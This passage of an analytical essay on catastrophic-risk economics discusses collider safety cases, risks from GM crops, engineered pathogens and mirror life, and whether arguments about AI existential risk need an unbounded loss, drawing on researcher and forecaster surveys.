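In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objected to how both groups presented their limits. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 percent. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed the phrase after Kent complained, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought authorisation again based on the revised review.

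Kent doubts that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also compares the limits with British policy on radioactive waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of accidents that might kill about five people. Scaling that policy up to everyone alive gives a limit of about 10^(−15) a year, or 10^(−22) if future generations count.

Kent stresses that these are upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk may be exactly zero. But he argues that when a limit is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

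Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made a cost-benefit calculation for RHIC. The Harvard Crimson reported the result as 600 expected deaths in a decade, or a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 6 billion people. At $5 million a life, for example, the expected loss is $3 billion, more than the $2 billion Congress was spending on the collider. Physicists at Harvard rejected the calculation. Posner's probability is five times the main supernova limit. With the strictest lunar limit, the expected loss would be at most $600,000. The method is reasonable, but the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody had been able to estimate.

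### The Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), five physicists reviewed the danger again in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). They calculated that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times, about 100,000 times the number of collisions the LHC was due to produce.

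By then most critics were worried about microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN's 2003 safety argument relied on black holes evaporating, which nobody had observed, and by 2008 the argument had shifted to cosmic rays. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is not enough to show that collisions are safe, because a fast, electrically neutral black hole might pass through the planet. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop one. Ellis and colleagues argue that dangerous black holes would have destroyed these stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe.

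The assessment of strangelet risk at the LHC relied on measurements from RHIC, which were consistent with particles coming from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot and would contain fewer surplus protons and neutrons per unit of volume, so they should be even less likely to make strangelets than those at RHIC.

The supernova argument is much weaker for the LHC. Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller, which raises their ten-year limit to roughly 1 in 1,000. If iron nuclei produce strangelets as readily as lead nuclei, the same astronomical observations give a limit of about 1 in 100 trillion.

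### Prior knowledge in place of observation

Weitzman's n and k, his measures of observation and prior knowledge, belong to a model of a quantity that can take any value, whereas a collider either destroys the Earth or doesn't. A standard Bayesian model for yes-or-no outcomes gives a close equivalent. Let n be the number of harmless collisions observed, and k the number that prior knowledge is worth. (Technically, beliefs about the risk per collision start as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and k.) The chance of a disaster in the next m collisions is then

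m / (n + k + m).

An experiment at CERN had already recorded about 2 × 10^12 collisions between lead nuclei, though at lower energy. With those observations and almost no prior knowledge, the chance of a disaster in RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions would be about 9 percent. The Moon adds the equivalent of 2 × 10^11 to 10^22 harmless collisions, depending on the assumptions. A theoretical risk of 10^(−46) per collision corresponds to a k of 10^46, which makes all these observations irrelevant.

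So prior knowledge can substitute for direct observation if people can trust it. It even determines n, because we use theory to decide which lunar collisions to count. With a k of 10^46 and any plausible limit on disutility, the amount worth paying to avoid the risk is far below a cent.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

It is hard to justify that much confidence in any theory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, once spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) for a black-hole disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

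P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. Then

P(X) = 10^(−9) × 0.999 + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6).

The risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. With η = 2 and λ = 100, the most the world should pay to remove the risk rises from about $7 million to $7 billion, at 2010 levels of output.

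A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. They count about 30 steps in the supernova argument, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument. Errors can also lie in the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

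RHIC's safety case had a gap too. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below 10^(−12) a year.

As that example suggests, a flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and much depends on P(X | not A). If it is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the risk in the calculation above is two in a billion. Ord and colleagues say that few people would claim to know P(X | not A). They calculate that if the LHC's safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15 percent to keep expected deaths under 1,000. That limit is not very demanding for strangelets. Even if each of the four conditions had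 a one in five chance of holding, all four would hold only 0.16 percent of the time, assuming they are independent. Keeping expected deaths below one would require a probability 1,000 times lower, which is much harder to defend.

Independent arguments make a safety case more reliable. If the theoretical argument and the cosmic-ray argument each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. But Kent notes that they are not independent, since the cosmic-ray limits also rely on theory. If a flaw in one meant a 10 percent chance of a flaw in the other, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000.

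Ord and colleagues also consider an objection much like Nordhaus's. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so their reasoning might seem to prohibit everything. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This argument removes many disasters from Nordhaus's list, but not strangelets, because physicists have described in some detail how they might destroy the Earth.

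### What the decision to run colliders reveals

According to Chicago Policy Review, Nordhaus sees the use of colliders as evidence that society will overlook minuscule chances of catastrophe. In his 2010 paper, Nordhaus wrote that societies tolerate a tiny probability of catastrophe when preventing it is ruinously expensive. Colliders do not fit that description, because preventing the danger would have meant only leaving them off and losing the experiments.

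The limit this decision places on λ also depends on the probability people believed. Suppose RHIC's results were worth $2 billion more than they cost. A society that knowingly accepted a risk of 2 × 10^(−8) for that gain would have a λ of no more than about 1,500, which allows both of the values Weitzman uses. If it knowingly accepted a risk of 10^(−5), its λ would be no more than 3. If it believed the theoretical figure of 2 × 10^(−35), its λ could be as high as 10^30.

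The physicists involved believed the lowest risk estimates. Ellis and colleagues found no basis for any conceivable threat, and when people proceed believing there is no risk, their decision doesn't show how much risk they would accept.

The public had little say in Brookhaven's risk review. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the laboratory's director chose the four reviewers, all physicists. An earlier review at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory was even less open. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, describes a committee that met in private to consider whether collisions of heavy nuclei might create a runaway form of matter. Its 1979 report was one page long, and when Kapusta asked the director's office for a copy, the staff could not find one.

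Kent proposes that societies agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone plans a hazardous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the outcome take part in the debate. Such an agreement would be much better evidence of what risks people will tolerate than laboratories' decisions to switch on their colliders.

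## Biotechnology: modified crops, engineered pathogens and mirror life

Weitzman's list of possible catastrophes has a single entry for biotechnology, which has to cover both genetically modified crops, grown commercially since the 1990s, and pathogens that somebody might engineer to be worse than natural ones. Today it would also have to cover mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Synthetic Biology* similarly lists dangers to food, the environment and public health, along with weapons, under one field. A single probability for all of this would mean very little, because the evidence, the speed of the harm and what people would have to give up to avoid it vary so much.

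### Natural selection as evidence about modified crops

Weitzman discusses only the crops in any detail. People fear that engineered genes will escape into wild plants and wreck ecosystems that took millions of years to evolve, but he thinks natural selection makes this implausible. Countless combinations of mutated genes have already arisen in nature, and only a tiny, very fit fraction survived. A crop designed for traits that people like should compete badly with those survivors. He treats this as prior knowledge, a high k, and concludes that a disaster from modified crops is extremely unlikely, while a climate disaster is "only" very unlikely. He adds that herbicide-resistant "superweeds" had so far been a minor problem, and that breeders could insert terminator genes to stop modified crops from reproducing.

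Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reserve the precautionary principle for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible destruction that can spread through a whole system. Anyone who wants to take such a risk must first show with near certainty that it is safe. They think modified crops fall under the principle because the plants can crossbreed with wild relatives and because so many people eat them. In 2014, almost 90 percent of the corn and 94 percent of the soybeans in the United States were genetically modified. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because even a bad accident would do only local damage, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle.

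Both sides appeal to nature's record. Taleb and colleagues argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, so further changes of that sort are safe. Those variations were mostly small and local, and harmful ones died out before they could spread. Selective breeding worked in much the same way. In their view, putting a fish gene into a tomato and planting the result worldwide does not work that way, so they refuse to count nature's trials as evidence about it. Weitzman had suggested that many small natural mutations are "perhaps comparable" to one large engineered change, and his high k depends on that comparison holding. The dispute resembles the one over which cosmic-ray collisions count as equivalent to a collider's, but here nobody has worked out how the answer changes with each assumption.

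Weitzman also considers different harms from Taleb and colleagues. His argument is about competition in the wild, so it has no bearing on whether a crop is safe to eat. Nor does it bear on whether a crop might fail everywhere at once, because a plant that could never survive in the wild can still cover millions of hectares if farmers sow it every year. Taleb and colleagues illustrate crop failure with the Irish potato famine, but those potatoes were conventionally bred, so the example is an argument against planting a single variety everywhere, modified or not.

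The largest difference is in the decision rule. Weitzman considers how likely a disaster is and ranks modified crops below climate change. Taleb and colleagues say that if the harm could be global, no benefit can justify the risk, however unlikely it is.

### Ruin as an infinite cost

This rule answers part of Nordhaus's objection. It excludes dangers that could do only local harm. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not kill everyone else, and the Loch Ness monster, if it existed, could hurt only people at Loch Ness. Taleb and colleagues also distrust new interventions meant to prevent disasters and mostly ask people to stop doing dangerous things, so their rule wouldn't produce an endless list of defence projects to pay for.

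It still puts no limit on the benefits people may have to give up. Golden rice, a variety modified to supply a precursor of vitamin A, could help poor populations whose diets lack the vitamin. Taleb and colleagues reply that fortified food can do the same job and that bad policy causes most hunger. Those are reasonable points about the size of the benefit, but under their rule its size should be irrelevant. Precaution has already halted the crop in the Philippines, where regulators approved commercial growing in 2021 but an appeals court stopped it in 2024 because it was not satisfied that the crop was safe.

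Taleb and colleagues argue for infinite harm differently from Weitzman. They measure harm by how long it lasts, so harm that lasts forever is infinite, and any probability of it outweighs gains that are "necessarily finite". By the same measure, a benefit that lasted forever would be infinite too. Their rule also needs a threshold below which a risk can be ignored, but it doesn't provide one. They treat natural variations as having practically zero risk because the Earth has survived trillions of them. But surviving a trillion trials shows only that the risk per trial is probably below a few in a trillion, and multiplying even that risk by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm.

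They have a better argument about repetition. If each gamble carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin after N gambles is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N,

which is 63 percent after 10,000 gambles and approaches 100 percent. A society that accepts one such risk because it is small can use the same reason to accept the next. The conclusion requires the risk per gamble to stay roughly constant, though. If experience halved it each time, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000.

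The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post about an earlier draft, called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and "biologically naive". That seems about right. The mathematics of ruin is sound if modified crops can cause ruin, but Taleb and colleagues infer the fat tail from an analogy between engineered crops and other tightly connected systems rather than estimating it from data on crops.

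### What the fields have shown

Farmers now grow modified crops on roughly 200 million hectares, and neither supporters nor critics predicted the results perfectly. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. However, the Academies called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

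Those weeds show a gap in Weitzman's argument. Herbicide resistance helps a plant little in a forest but a great deal in a field that a farmer sprays every year, so nature's earlier trials were a poor guide to which plants would thrive there. Most of the weeds evolved resistance themselves rather than acquiring it from the crops, but engineered genes have escaped too. A herbicide-resistant grass spread from test fields in Oregon in 2003 and established itself outside them. The terminator genes that Weitzman counted on never reached the market. Taleb and colleagues were therefore right that people cannot reliably contain these plants, though so far their escape has not led to catastrophe, as Weitzman argued.

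A harmless record of about 30 years offers little reassurance by itself. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on such a record to declaring Russian roulette safe after surviving a round. Under the yes-or-no model from the collider section, someone who started with almost no prior knowledge and saw 30 harmless years would still put the chance of ruin in the next year at about 3 percent.

If the harm from modified crops has a fat tail, we should expect smaller disasters before larger ones. Suppose disasters that kill a thousand times as many people are a thousand times rarer. If 30 years pass without modified crops causing a disaster that kills a million people, we can be about 95 percent confident that such disasters happen less than once every ten years on average. Disasters that kill a billion would then happen less than once every 10,000 years. This reasoning fails if the damage builds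 up unnoticed and arrives all at once, and it doesn't rule out a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion, but it does make modified crops a weak candidate for unlimited concern.

### Why past pandemics are only a partial guide

Infectious disease has a much worse record than modified crops. In a 2020 article, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found that the distribution of death tolls has a tail so fat that a power law fitted to it has an infinite average. The true average is finite, because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive.

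The survival of our species also limits how high the risk of extinction from natural diseases could be. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural pandemics had a 1 in 20,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 22,000. The real risk is therefore probably lower, even allowing for the fact that only survivors can do the calculation.

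Neither record is much of a guide to engineered pathogens. Taleb and colleagues point out that natural selection tends to limit highly lethal diseases, since hosts who die quickly infect fewer people. A deliberately altered pathogen would not necessarily have gone through that process. The risk also depends on how many people have the skills and the motive, and both can change within a few years. Well-documented accidents and attacks are few and mostly small, such as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, which killed at least 66 people. There may be little time to learn from a large one. Weitzman thought a climate catastrophe would leave somewhat more opportunity for correction than a biotechnological one.

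### What forecasters expect

Estimates therefore rest mainly on judgement. The largest structured attempt to produce them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events months or a few years ahead. Participants first forecast individually, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on near-term questions and for persuasive explanations. On long-term questions, whose answers nobody could check, they also scored participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts for engineered pathogens.

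| Event by 2100 | Biosecurity experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of about 4 for the smaller disaster and 100 for extinction, as one would expect if evidence constrains the centre of a distribution much better than its tail. This gap matters a good deal for policy, even with a limit on disutility. With η = 2 and λ = 100, society would give up as much as 50 percent of its consumption to remove the extinction risk estimated by the experts, but only 1 percent to remove the risk estimated by the superforecasters. The tournament could not determine which group was closer to the truth. Experts may overestimate a danger they have chosen to work on, and superforecasters earned their reputations on questions unlike this one.

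In 2025 the same institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters on a narrower question, the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI systems could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the 1.5 percent estimate fell to 0.4 percent. These estimates are also opinions, but they are more useful than an estimate of extinction alone because they compare the risk with and without particular policies.

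Screening has wide support. According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity organisations, the heads of major AI companies, national security experts and DNA suppliers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The UK government says in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) that biological risks regularly top its National Risk Register. The case for screening doesn't depend on assuming an infinite loss. If screening cut the annual risk of such an epidemic by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent at least 100 expected deaths a year, and probably far more, because the estimate also includes larger epidemics.

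### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped for years to create mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* against doing so.

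Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, concentrate on bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. They might also be unaffected by the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could then behave like an invasive species and become a permanent source of infection. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. They acknowledge that their analysis is uncertain and that mirror bacteria would have trouble using some natural nutrients, but they doubt this would stop the bacteria.

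Weitzman's defence of modified crops does not apply to mirror bacteria, because nature has never tested them against ordinary life. Evolution proceeds in small steps and could not have reversed all of an organism's molecules at once. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how Ed Regis and George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, found it reassuring to think of mirror life as a contained system that would not interact with the rest of biology. Church later signed the warning in *Science*. The lack of interaction would protect ordinary life only if it did not need its defences against mirror bacteria, because those defences also depend on interaction.

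The warning's supporters also don't expect safeguards to work well enough. *Microbial Primer*, a review of mirror bacteria, notes that no laboratory's containment is perfect. The World Health Organization (WHO) says in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that scientists could probably develop some treatments for people but would likely be unable to protect every affected species.

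There is still time to decide, since Adamala and colleagues think the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. The usual strategy of watching for problems and correcting them is less promising. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that there are few reliable warning signs and that containment could become impossible with the first successful experiment. But researchers can learn something without taking that risk by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

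### The response in 2025 and 2026

After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged the risks low for mirror molecules but extraordinarily high for self-replicating mirror life, and called for international "red lines".

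According to GCBR Organization Updates, in 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that mirror organisms should never exist, and the British government promised to work on identifying and reducing the risk. Neither step prohibits anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. It says that regulating the technologies that would make mirror life possible will need more discussion.

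It is unclear whether anyone still wants to build a mirror organism. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported in February 2026 that the scientists behind the warning did not believe anyone was actively pursuing mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues wrote in July that some laboratories had stated the goal of constructing a mirror cell. Both may be true, since a laboratory can announce a goal years before working on it, or abandon it later.

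### Is this unlimited concern?

Adamala and colleagues weigh the risks against the benefits. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. The proposed halt therefore gives up little except a possibly cheaper way to make those molecules, some speculative cell therapies and the satisfaction of scientific curiosity. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that discussion so far has focused on the dangers, and these benefits might be larger than they look.

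Neither the *Science* warning nor WHO gives a probability of disaster, but a rough calculation shows how high it would have to be to justify a halt to work on mirror bacteria. Suppose the halt cost the world $1 billion a year, about a hundred-thousandth of its output. With λ = 100, it would be worth that price if it reduced the annual risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that without a halt, once the technology existed, there would be a 1 percent chance each year that someone released mirror bacteria. The halt would then be worth its cost if a release had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending civilisation. If it prevented only half of the releases, because determined groups ignored it, that threshold would double to 1 in 50,000.

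Dozens of specialists have described how the harm could happen and have found no reliable way to stop it, so putting the danger below either figure would take strong evidence. Nothing in this calculation is infinite, and a high enough cost would make the halt unjustified. If the halt cost $1 trillion a year and worked perfectly, it would still be justified only if a release had at least a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation.

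The Asilomar statement puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror life, much as Taleb and colleagues do for modified crops. That burden is easier to defend for mirror life, which nobody has created and few people would miss, than for modified crops, which already help to feed much of the world.

Decisions are harder for research that has other uses. Adamala and colleagues would stop work aimed at mirror bacteria and prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but they would allow most research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells. WHO reports that some scientists would also rule out making mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines that would assemble mirror proteins. In a 2025 *Nature* commentary listed by *Mirror Life* (2025), T. Zhu considered whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. At a GESDA panel in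 2026, Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines rather than global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger.

Each wider restriction has to be worth its own cost. If banning an additional tool cost another $10 billion a year in lost medicines and knowledge, then with λ = 100 it would have to reduce the annual risk by a further 1 in a million. A ban on the final steps might already have removed most of the risk, leaving too little for the wider ban to prevent. A rule that treats any chance of ruin as infinitely bad would require the wider ban if it reduced the risk at all.

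## Whether the case for AI risk depends on an unlimited tail

Artificial intelligence was part of the dispute from the start. Weitzman mentioned "runaway computer systems" and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement", but neither economist discussed the danger further. Weitzman admitted that he ranked climate change above the other dangers based on perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

People who worry about AI use at least three arguments, often together. The argument from probability is that catastrophe has a several percent chance of happening, which is high enough to act on in the ordinary way. The argument from precaution is that nobody can rule a catastrophe out, so caution should come first. The argument from stakes is that even a tiny probability matters because so much could be lost. Nordhaus's objection is much stronger against some of these arguments than others.

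### The argument from probability

Katja Grace, who runs a survey of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, makes this argument cautiously in the group's *FAQ*. She sees little reason to think the researchers' forecasts are highly reliable. But she argues that they disprove the assumption that nobody in the field is worried, and so give us reason to investigate the danger seriously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from well-known people's estimates of the chance of "doom", which range from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that these people do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

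This argument doesn't need infinite disutility or a fat tail. A 5 percent chance of killing everyone alive means 400 million expected deaths, and no reasonable limit on disutility makes that a small loss. In one example from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner with η = 1.5 would accept at most a 0.0028 percent risk of immediate extinction in exchange for economic growth of 30 percent a year, though this maximum depends heavily on η. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who distrust all such estimates, write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a 10 percent risk over a few decades would obviously be a top priority.

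Uncertainty about the probability does not create a fat tail either. If p is the unknown probability of catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause, then

expected loss = E[p] · L.

Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 20 percent should act as if it were about 10 percent. However uncertain p is, the expected loss cannot exceed L. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, the possible losses have no upper limit.

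A high probability of catastrophe is not enough to justify a particular effort. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) points out that the case for an action depends on how much it lowers that probability. (A Pascal's mugging is a demand that people give something up for a tiny chance of a huge payoff.) One person may be able to do almost nothing to prevent a disaster, even a likely one.

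Suppose 100,000 people working together could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each person's share of that reduction would be one in ten million, which would save an expected 800 of the 8 billion people now alive. The case for their work would not depend on astronomical stakes, though it would if their combined effort lowered the risk by only a trillionth as much.

### The argument from precaution

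The mathematician Olle Häggström, whom Weitzman thanked for comments on his 2009 paper, gives a version of this argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He considers whether the usual case for AI risk might fail because, roughly, there are objective moral truths that an AI far more intelligent than people would discover and act on, so that it would not harm us. Häggström is sceptical but cannot exclude this. He argues that the possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. Since a risk is just a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, he concludes that the risk remains and that prudence favours taking it seriously.

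Weitzman called the dismal theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where the possible loss is unlimited. He also objected to treating small probabilities as zero.

By Weitzman's test, people know little about the danger from AI. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe or a near miss on that scale, so n is low. There is also no established theory of how a system more capable than people would behave, so k is low too. Climate scientists at least have the physics of the greenhouse effect. By his own method, AI should rank near the top of Weitzman's list, whatever his intuition was in 2009.

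However, the argument from precaution doesn't establish how much precaution to take. A nonzero probability could be 5 percent or 10^(−20), and if disutility has a limit, these justify very different responses. The difference stops mattering only if the loss is infinite, in which case we would also have to make unlimited sacrifices to avoid asteroids and strangelets. Häggström doesn't need to assume an infinite loss, because he claims only that the risk from AI is real. That assumption is necessary for the stronger claim that a risk we can't rule out should override everything else.

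### The argument from stakes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2013 article on existential risks that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10^8 of those lives in expectation. With a larger estimate of future lives, an even smaller reduction in risk would save as many. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies similar reasoning to AI, using Blaise Pascal's argument that belief in God is a good bet because the possible reward is so great.

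This argument is the most vulnerable to Nordhaus's asteroid example. Like that example, it depends on unlimited disutility but not on a fat tail, and it has all the problems that Beckstead and Thomas found in reckless theories.

At very low probabilities, it is also unclear what action the argument supports. As with the dropped pencil, the risks on both sides may cancel out, because an AI that might end civilisation might also prevent a war or pandemic that would otherwise end it.

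Speculative plans also tend to disappoint. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes that the more uncertain people are, the more they may have overestimated the plan that looks best to them. But it also criticises people who dismiss all work on existential risk because some of its supporters have appealed to one-in-a-sextillion chances. People routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them, as *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out, so ordinary reasoning is enough to justify concern about a danger at least that likely.

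### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Much therefore depends on whether the probability really is a few percent. The best-known estimates come from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, responded. Each received one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

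The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent estimates from a panel that it surveys every few months. One earlier round, the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

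The table also includes the institute's 2022 tournament, which supplied the forecasts for engineered pathogens.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
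| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

These rows do not show a trend, because they cover different events. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction, and people who have permanently lost control of their future might still be alive and even comfortable.

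The medians also don't show how widely the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean of all the answers was 16.2 percent, about three times the median. Someone who gives every answer equal weight should use the mean, because the expected loss depends on E[p].

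In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues instead that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, and thinks it is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. These figures may fairly describe the most likely case, but decision-makers also have to allow for the less likely case in which the risk is much higher.

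Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. This agreement adds little evidence because, as Kauk warns, the answers are not independent judgements, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer to nearly the same question was between 40 and 60 percent among people who came to a Harvard event on the subject.

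In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most, rather than asking for probabilities. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. This doesn't contradict a median estimate of 5 percent, since someone can believe in a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about harm that is almost certain. But it suggests that surveys about extinction exaggerate how much researchers think about it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that AI Impacts' questions presume an existential threat.

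### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI. Insurers use records of similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A reliable theory can replace such records, as it partly does for asteroids, where scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. The third way is to cite the forecaster's own record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

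The survey results give reasons for doubt. Researchers gave a median probability of 10 percent for a catastrophe caused by loss of control and 5 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way. The first event is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger effect of wording in the same survey. The median date for AI that can do most human jobs was more than 69 years earlier than the date for the full automation of labour.

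Discussion does not seem to bring people's views much closer. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds. In a later project with 22 people, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record that they overestimate rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is otherwise as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the perfect one to score reliably better under a common scoring rule.

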